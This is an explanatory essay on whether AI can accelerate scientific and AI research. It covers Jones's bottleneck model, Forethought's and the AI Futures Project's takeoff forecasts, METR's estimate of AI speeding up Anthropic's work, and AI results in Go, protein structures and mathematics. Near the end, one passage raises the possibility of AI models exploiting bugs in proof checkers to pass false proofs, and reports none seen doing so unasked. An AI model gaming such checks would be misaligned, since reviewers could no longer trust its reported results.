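Here *s* is the machines' share of research spending. Jones usually sets it to one third, because about two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labour. If θ is −1, then b is one half. For a hundredfold improvement, λ^(−b) is 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.7, and research becomes about 2.04 times as fast. A tenfold improvement makes research 1.68 times as fast, and even an unlimited improvement makes it only 2.25 times as fast.

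The limit of 2.25 is the product of two 1.5-fold gains. With a harmonic average, the times the tasks take add up, and when a laboratory divides its money optimally among tasks, each task's share of the time equals its share of the spending. If the machines' third of the work becomes instant and free, research takes two thirds as long, so it is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the saved money on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast again.

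By the same reasoning, if θ = −1 and AI makes some tasks instant and free, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that originally went to the other tasks. AI can't replace most laboratory buildings or particle accelerators. If it could perfect only half of what machines now do, the tasks it hadn't improved would account for five sixths of the original spending, and research could go at most 1.44 times as fast.

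### Taking over human tasks

The limit rises quickly if AI also takes over work that people do now. Suppose machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of the human tasks. The tasks left to people originally accounted for half of all spending, so research can become at most four times as fast. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks, the tasks left to people originally accounted for one fifteenth of spending, and research can become at most 225 times as fast.

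To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If it took over fewer, even millions of AI geniuses would not be enough. Past that threshold, the more tasks AI takes over, the less the machines need to improve. They must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

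The 225-fold figure assumes that all machines, including centrifuges and telescopes, become productive without limit. Jones acknowledges that such large gains would be harder to reach if AI did only some of the machine tasks. The right-hand column below applies his model to the case where AI is perfect at every task it takes over from people but existing equipment does not improve.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if all machines improve without limit | Greatest speed-up if existing equipment stays the same |
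|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| All | No limit | 9 |

If a third of research spending goes on equipment and materials that AI can't improve, an AI that did all the human work perfectly and for free would make research at most nine times as fast on the same budget.

Much smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times as well off after 150 years. At 1.8% they would be about 15 times as well off.

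### Why mathematics and medicine differ

In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could do almost all of it. If people still had to do 2% of the work, such as deciding which theorems are interesting, the limit with θ = −1 would be 2,500. Drug development depends far more on physical experiments. If half of its spending went on laboratory tests and clinical trials that AI couldn't improve, the limit would be four. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why the same AI could transform one field and affect another only modestly.

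*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts biology, which has a lot of data for AI to search, with physics, where few results contradict existing theories. Physics may therefore offer AI less to work with, even though it is more mathematical.

Jones thinks slow progress in one field can also limit the benefits of fast progress in another. For example, proving more theorems would not by itself feed people, and curing every cancer would not greatly extend the life of someone about to die of heart disease. In his talk, he pointed out that computers can do about 10¹⁷ times as many calculations per dollar as they could 50 years ago, yet the economy's overall productivity has only about tripled.

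This comparison shows that computers can't replace everything else in the economy, but it is weak evidence that θ is as low as −1. When θ is 0, the gains from improving computers have no ceiling. Yet if computers account for 3% of spending, making them 10¹⁷ times as good would still raise output only about threefold. A low share of spending can therefore limit the effect of an enormous improvement almost as much as a strong bottleneck can.

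Forethought argues that slow fields would not hold back the rest, because overall progress depends on the average field. The world could then make a century's progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is reasonable if progress means the growth of knowledge, since new theorems add to knowledge even when medicine stalls. It is less convincing as a claim about health or living standards.

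### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limit depends heavily on θ. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks and all machines become infinitely productive, the limit is 15 at θ = −∞, 225 at θ = −1 and 3,375 at θ = −½.

Jones's main evidence for a θ near −1 comes from research teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) gave scientists and inventors scores based on the citations to their work, then tested how well the scores predicted the impact of what they produced together. The weaker members mattered more than the stronger ones, and a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores. For two people with scores of 1 and 9, that is 1.8, far below the ordinary average of 5. Estimates of θ were negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied, and about −1 in the typical field.

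This is good evidence that brilliant people can't fully make up for weaker colleagues. But Jones uses variation in the people on a team to estimate what would happen if the machines changed, and he assumes that the same principles apply. A leading scientist may also save the best ideas for strong collaborators and write minor papers with students. The students would then seem to hold the team back even if they did their tasks well. And if a weak team member is the bottleneck, an AI could take over that person's work, which a busy human colleague might not have time to do.

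Citation scores for human scientists also cover too narrow a range to show what would happen if one input grew a millionfold, and θ might be quite different at that scale.

Jones also points to fields where machines already far outperform people. One large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime to calculate by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't seem to be improving dramatically faster than before. He admits that it's hard to know how to measure this. And without computers, progress in economics might have slowed as the easier questions ran out.

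There are better reasons to expect a harmonic average in some systems, such as computer programs. Under Amdahl's law, a program's speed is a weighted harmonic average of the speeds of its parts. If one part takes a third of the running time, speeding it up can make the whole program at most 1.5 times as fast. But programmers often rewrite a slow program so that it no longer needs the slow part.

There is even less agreement about AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated how well researchers' thinking can replace computing power. One of its models implied that thinking is a good substitute, and another implied that it is almost no substitute.

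### The case for weaker bottlenecks

Forethought's prediction of a century's progress in ten years depends on bottlenecks being weaker. Forethought first sets physical limits aside and calculates how much research effort would have to grow. Because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, a tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace. Together, these require about a 600-fold increase in effort over the decade.

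Forethought then adds physical labour and equipment to the model. It gives thinking 70% of the weight, based on labour's share of American research spending, and physical inputs the other 30%. It combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which is equivalent to setting θ to 0. Limited physical inputs then slow progress, but enough extra thinking can always compensate for them. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so it concludes that there would be more than enough thinking to compensate.

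The limit depends heavily on the formula. With Forethought's weights and a fixed amount of physical input, ten million times as much thinking gives about 80,000 times as much total research effort. If θ were −1 and 30% of spending still went on physical inputs, no amount of thinking could raise research effort more than about elevenfold. Forethought's 70% weight on thinking is also probably too high, because research labour includes technicians who feed mice and fill test tubes.

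Forethought also considers a more pessimistic model, in which AI researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment after another. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times as much effort would still raise annual productivity growth from about 1.5% to 19.6%, but Forethought concedes that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

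### Larger budgets and longer periods

Jones calculates his speed-ups for a fixed research budget. In his model, doubling the budget initially doubles the rate of progress, and successful AI could lead to much larger budgets. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI increases a company's revenue, and the revenue pays for more computers and data, which improve the AI further. They say this is already happening at individual companies. Governments would also have good reason to spend more, as Jones estimates that every dollar of research returns at least five dollars to society.

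But Jones also assumes that research wages stay the same. A single laboratory can easily use its savings to hire 50% more technicians, but if every laboratory tried this at once, wages would rise, and training enough new technicians would take years. His model may therefore overestimate how quickly research would speed up.

His results also show only how fast progress would be immediately after AI improved, before new discoveries had made the next ones easier or harder. The evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests part of the speed-up would fade. In that respect, the model overstates AI's long-run effect unless the AI keeps improving.

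### Ways around a bottleneck

Capable researchers might also change which tasks are necessary. Amodei expects that intelligence will be "heavily bottlenecked" at first but that AI will find more and more ways around the obstacles. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or AI could help improve the clinical trial system.

This is compatible with Jones's model. When researchers replace an animal experiment with a computer simulation, they move a task into the part of research that AI can improve. They can also learn more from each remaining experiment. In the model, the greatest possible speed-up rises in proportion to the productivity of the remaining tasks, so if each experiment became 4.4 times as informative, the limit would rise from 2.25 to about 10.

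Forethought expects gains of this kind because AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the best experiments and analysing the results. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds is toxic, and a test can show whether any chosen mixture contains it. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time takes only 10, because 10 halvings can single out one compound among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A cleverer researcher could run all 10 tests at once by numbering the compounds in binary and testing one mixture for each digit, made of every compound with a 1 in that position. But without some other clue about which compound is toxic, no researcher, however intelligent, could reliably find it in fewer than 10 tests.

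Real experiments are messier, and scientists already use many efficient designs, so the gains would probably be smaller. Simulations can replace experiments only where researchers already understand a system well enough to simulate it, and checking that understanding requires real data.

AI could shorten clinical trials, without skipping them, by developing more effective drugs. Amodei argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to distinguish its effect from chance. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved the mRNA ones in nine months. Amodei thinks trials of very effective drugs could take about a year, although drugs against ageing would take much longer to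 test because ageing takes decades.

Removing one bottleneck can also create new work for people. In a commentary that Jones cites, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research tasks. New instruments produce new kinds of results, and people have to decide what to do with them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the opposite possibility, in which better AI steadily reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Each 1% improvement in technology reduces this share by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement cuts the share to a tenth. Under Jones's rule for θ = −1, that would raise the limit on research speed a hundredfold if all other tasks became instant and free. If μ is only 0.1, the same improvement would raise the limit about 2.5-fold.

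An intelligence explosion depends mainly on AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers, so AI could cause one without overcoming the bottlenecks in every field. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on other sciences will be smaller than people imagine, because those sciences will still have to wait for experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues think even AI research will probably have "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the process until the parts it can't improve hold back the rest.

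## How do takeoff forecasts use differences between human researchers?

AI research matters most for takeoff because a better AI model can help design and test its successor. Most AI experiments also run on computers, so they avoid many of the delays in medical research. Some forecasters start from the differences between human AI researchers to estimate how much faster AI research would go with more able ones.

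The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The model calls this AI a "superhuman AI researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, and may or may not reach superintelligence.

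### What good taste is worth

In the model, a company's research effort is the number of experiments it can run multiplied by its taste. A typical researcher has a taste of 1. In its original version, the best researcher in a thousand had a taste of 3.7, so that person would learn as much from 1,000 experiments as a typical researcher would from 3,700.

In the model, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same amount. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the multiplier is about 1.53 per standard deviation. The model applies the same multiplier to AI beyond the human range. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be at least nine standard deviations above the median, and an AI at that level would have about 45 times the median taste. The model also caps taste, so gains far above the human range are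 smaller than this multiplier would give.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. The forecasters had a survey with 12 responses, which gave some support for a constant multiplier because the answers implied that a standard deviation was worth about as much near the top of the profession as across the whole upper half. But the respondents were judging other researchers from memory, and nobody had measured what those researchers would have achieved with identical experiments.

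In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimate of the gap from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from a test of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also used 4, and Brendan Halstead used 4.35. The differences between these estimates are small within the human range, but they grow when the forecasters extrapolate beyond it. At nine standard deviations, a gap of 3.7 becomes 45 and a gap of 4.35 becomes 71.

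Researchers' salaries suggest that companies think good decisions are valuable, but they don't show that anyone's taste is hundreds of times better. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that star researchers earn over $30 million a year, while postdocs earn around $50,000. It describes the idea that the stars are simply far better as the naive explanation. A small difference in ability can be worth a lot of money, because someone who directs $1 billion worth of computing and gets 3% more out of it than the next candidate is worth an extra $30 million.

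The model calculates a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, excluding anyone AI has already surpassed. This may also undervalue the best people, because in practice a few senior people choose the direction for everyone else, so their taste probably matters more than their share of the staff suggests.

### When better taste feeds on itself

Taste could produce an intelligence explosion because AI with better taste finds better software, which leads to AI with even better taste. However, each software improvement makes the next one harder to find, which counteracts this feedback.

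The model compares the two effects using effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency. Each doubling of effective compute doubles AI's taste *m* times and the difficulty of further progress β (beta) times. If the company has a fixed number of computers and experiments, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β), so it rises over time if *m* is larger than β and falls if *m* is smaller.

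Suppose β is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. If *m* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, an endless series of doublings would take less than three and a half years, although physical limits would end the series early. If *m* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, and progress keeps slowing unless the company buys more computers.

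The forecasters call the first case a "taste-only singularity" because it needs no extra computers and no further improvement in coding. It happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings from late 2025. Some of the other simulations also reached superintelligence quickly. In the median simulation, AI took five years to go from automating all coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

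The human gap affects *m* directly. An AI's taste depends on how many standard deviations it gains as effective compute grows, and on how much each standard deviation is worth. The forecasters call the first the taste slope. In August 2026 Lifland put it at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3, so they disagreed about it more than about the human gap. The time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope.

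The forecast is also sensitive to how much computing power limits research. The forecasters' 90% range for how much infinitely fast coding would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The choice of model matters at least as much. The group's earlier model predicted fully automated coding in 2027 or 2028, and this one predicted it in 2032, mainly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled automation and less because of new evidence about AI.

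### A company with slower staff

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested comparing an ordinary AI company with an imaginary one that has the same total computing power but slower, fewer and less able staff. This comparison doesn't need an estimate of research taste. Most people would expect the imaginary company to make much slower progress. If they are right, thinking must matter a great deal at today's companies, and a third company with faster, more numerous and more able staff should make faster progress than both.

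The last step of that argument does not necessarily follow, because it depends on how thinking and computing power combine to produce research. Suppose the two are equally important, and compare imaginary staff who think 50 times slower than real ones with staff who think 50 times faster. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula that Forethought uses, the slow staff would make research about 7 times slower, and the fast staff would make it about 7 times faster. Under the harmonic average that Jones uses for bottlenecks, the slow staff would make research about 25 times slower, but the fast staff would make it less than twice as fast. So someone can consistently believe that slow staff would be a disaster and that fast staff would barely help.

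A defender of the comparison could reply that it would be a suspicious coincidence if extra thinking stopped being useful almost exactly at the level companies have today. But companies choose how to divide their money between staff and computers, and they have no reason to hire people who would mostly wait for experiments, so we should expect some balance between the two. However, companies struck that balance when thinking was expensive, and they have had little reason to look for research methods that use a huge amount of thinking and few experiments.

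Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. A key conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, because researchers often have to run expensive experiments to find better algorithms. Five people is a small sample, and none of them had worked in such a company, but they know how much of their own time they spend waiting for experiments.

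AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used almost the same numbers to define a "superhuman coder". A company with this system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them, so the forecasters treat taste, the skill of choosing experiments, as a later stage.

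### Can software progress sustain itself?

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought rely mainly on how quickly AI developers have made software more efficient, reducing the computing power needed for the same performance. If AI systems do the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

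If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in 25% less time, but if it takes three times as much, it arrives in 50% more time. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how much researchers differ, because it works even if all AI researchers are equally good and only their number grows. The AI Futures forecasters prefer to focus on taste because they expect better coding to matter less and less once a company has run out of computing power for experiments.

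The historical record is hard to use, though, because AI companies added researchers and computers at the same time. If software improved quickly mainly because researchers could run more experiments, the trend will overstate what additional researchers could do with a fixed number of computers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, doubt that software progress would sustain itself because they think a shortage of computing power would soon limit what extra research effort could achieve.

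### More progress from the same experiments?

Both sides agree that experiments need computing power, but they disagree about how much more a better researcher could learn from the same amount of it. A good researcher can abandon a failing experiment after an hour instead of a week, test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, or notice that an old result already contains the answer. Companies with plenty of AI labour could also move towards kinds of research that need more thought and less computing, which Lifland gives as one reason to expect a faster takeoff than the forecasting model predicts.

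Small tests can mislead, however, because some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, and finding out which requires a large model. Researchers also develop taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and some of what they have learned stops applying as methods change. An AI could absorb every paper and research log at once, but after that its taste might improve only as fast as new experimental results came in. If so, taste depends partly on the number of experiments, and the forecasting model's assumption that the two are separate quantities is wrong.

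The latest evidence from inside a company partly supports both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power its training runs used. A company can therefore make much better models without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with relatively little computing power because it has already used a lot on experiments to find out how.

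The AI Futures model combines coding and computing power with a formula equivalent to a θ of about −0.16 in Jones's model, so the bottleneck is much weaker than with Jones's usual −1 but slightly stronger than with Forethought's 0. It then multiplies the result by taste, so doubling taste always doubles progress, however little computing power there is. Sceptics have good reason to question this assumption, because it exempts the most important human skill from the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well thinking can replace computing power conflict, so they don't settle the matter.

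### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters can now use evidence from a real company as well as hypothetical ones. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

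METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The tasks had clear right answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower.

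*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

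Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is exactly what the dispute over computing power needs. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

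The size of the effect surprised some experts. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

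OpenAI's data show an even sharper change on a different measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

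This doesn't mean AI research became seven times as fast. Nobody has a fixed rate for converting loss into ability. OpenAI has published results for only 13 models, so the second line depends on a few of them. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, which may be an unusual kind of text to predict. The data don't show whether help from AI, larger training runs or a new human idea caused the acceleration. Still, the acceleration is harder to dismiss now that two companies' data show it on two different measures.

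### The November 2026 forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the same figure. The same calculation with the 1.4 for all developers gives only about 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If computing power matters as much as employees' thinking, employees would have to become 2.9 times as productive under the Cobb-Douglas formula, or 5.7 times under the harmonic average.

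In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They reached this view by comparing several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
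| Extend the growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of Davidson's, assuming software progress sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

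The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same company's data and two depend on employees' estimates of their own productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, whereas an earlier METR study measured a gain of only 4 to 20%. METR's figure was probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, but the gap still suggests that self-reports can be far too high.

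The February 2027 date has a different weakness. The 1.7 estimate was so far from the model's predictions that only unusual simulations match it, and they may match for the wrong reason. In most of them, AI's taste had already reached the level of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If the real cause was mostly faster coding, AI's taste could be lower and the later stages could take longer. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

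### If the gap between researchers is mostly luck

People judge AI researchers largely by their successes, which depend partly on luck. Luck mostly averages out over a physicist's career of 50 papers, but a young AI researcher's great reputation may rest on two or three training runs. An early success also tends to bring a researcher a larger share of the company's computers, which makes the next success more likely. Respondents to the survey behind the AI Futures model could therefore have mistaken a good deal of luck and privilege for taste.

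Suppose the best researcher in a thousand gets only 1.5 times as much from the same experiments as a typical one, and luck explains the rest of the apparent fourfold gap. An AI nine standard deviations above the middle would then have a taste of about 3 instead of 56, and *m* would fall by about 70%. In the earlier example with β at 1, *m* would drop from 1.5 to 0.44. A takeoff driven by taste alone would then be slow instead of fast, because each doubling of efficiency would take about 47% longer than the last instead of 29% less time.

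AI could still speed up research by coding faster and working around the clock, neither of which depends on taste. But if success is mostly luck, the best way to have more successes is to make more attempts, and most attempts in AI research need computing power. The pace of takeoff would then depend mainly on how quickly companies could get more chips, much as Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

Even if human researchers differ only slightly in skill, better taste may still be possible, because people with similar brains and training could all be about equally far from the best possible choices. The standard deviation between people would then be a poor unit for measuring AI, and forecasters would need to test AI's taste directly. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where researchers can check the answers. Luck largely averages out in a test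 with many such tasks, unlike in the record of someone whose reputation rests on a few big successes.

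## Has research sped up where AI already outperforms experts?

P-Zero's test compares AI with experts on separate tasks, so it can't show whether a whole field speeds up once AI outperforms its experts. In a few fields, AI already outperforms the best humans at an important part of the work. These fields provide the most direct evidence of how far the record of exceptional people applies to superhuman ability.

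### Go and protein shapes

Go players have had superhuman help since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little for over sixty years, then rose sharply. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

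Human genius didn't improve professional Go as much as AI did. Lee Chang-ho dominated the game in the 1990s, yet the average quality of professional moves hardly changed. One likely reason is that other players couldn't ask him about every position, whereas anyone can run a strong program at home. So part of the improvement after AI came from having unlimited copies of an expert. The study ends in 2021 and doesn't show whether players kept improving faster or made a one-time gain.

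Biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does and which drugs might bind to it, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had already determined. By 2022 its developers had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experiments had determined.

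Experimental work grew much less. Biologists added about 14,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank in 2020 and about 15,000 in 2024. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new structures by over 40%, but the most productive laboratories may also have been the quickest to adopt it.

Finding a protein's shape is also only an early step towards developing a drug. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results for drugs that companies had found with many kinds of AI. In phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65%. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as other drugs. With only ten drugs, even if the true rate were 60%, four or fewer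 would succeed about one time in six. But the pattern makes sense if AI was better at designing molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so the bottleneck models predict much larger gains in their field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI calls this the first prominent open problem that AI solved on its own. The company began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September that model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

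On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. The 372 problems included 90 of the 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, excluding the cost of training the model. Some problems cost far more. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem,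 which concerns the equations of fluid motion, according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Four results from the autumn show how much the problems and methods varied.

| Problem | Open since | Time the AI took | Earlier human progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Months, with an expert guiding it | Much of modern number theory |
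| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | No separate figure; the October results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | Exponent lowered from 3 to about 2.37 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | No figure; proof on 18 October, computer-checkable version a day later | Proof in two dimensions in 2019 |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | Proof on the third day of a run | Proofs of special cases |

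The Riemann hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

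Most of the October results needed much less guidance and came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. One of them concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. The obvious method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids, and decades of human work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25 with what Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls a completely different approach. In November OpenAI also proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

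The local smoothing conjecture is a proposed limit on how strongly waves can focus at a typical moment. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous conjectures. The main new idea was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026).

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an unreleased Claude model, and The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports how quickly the proof came.

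### Can people check and understand the proofs?

All four results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe how they checked it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

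A bug in a proof checker could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, but he hasn't seen one try to exploit them without being asked. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November nobody had retracted an AI result with a Lean proof, though people had retracted several without one. When Leech and colleagues counted in October, 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

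A correct proof can still be almost impossible to read. The computer scientist Henry Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one paper in his field spends pages on routine material and then passes over the crucial step as if it were obvious. He writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and reports asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

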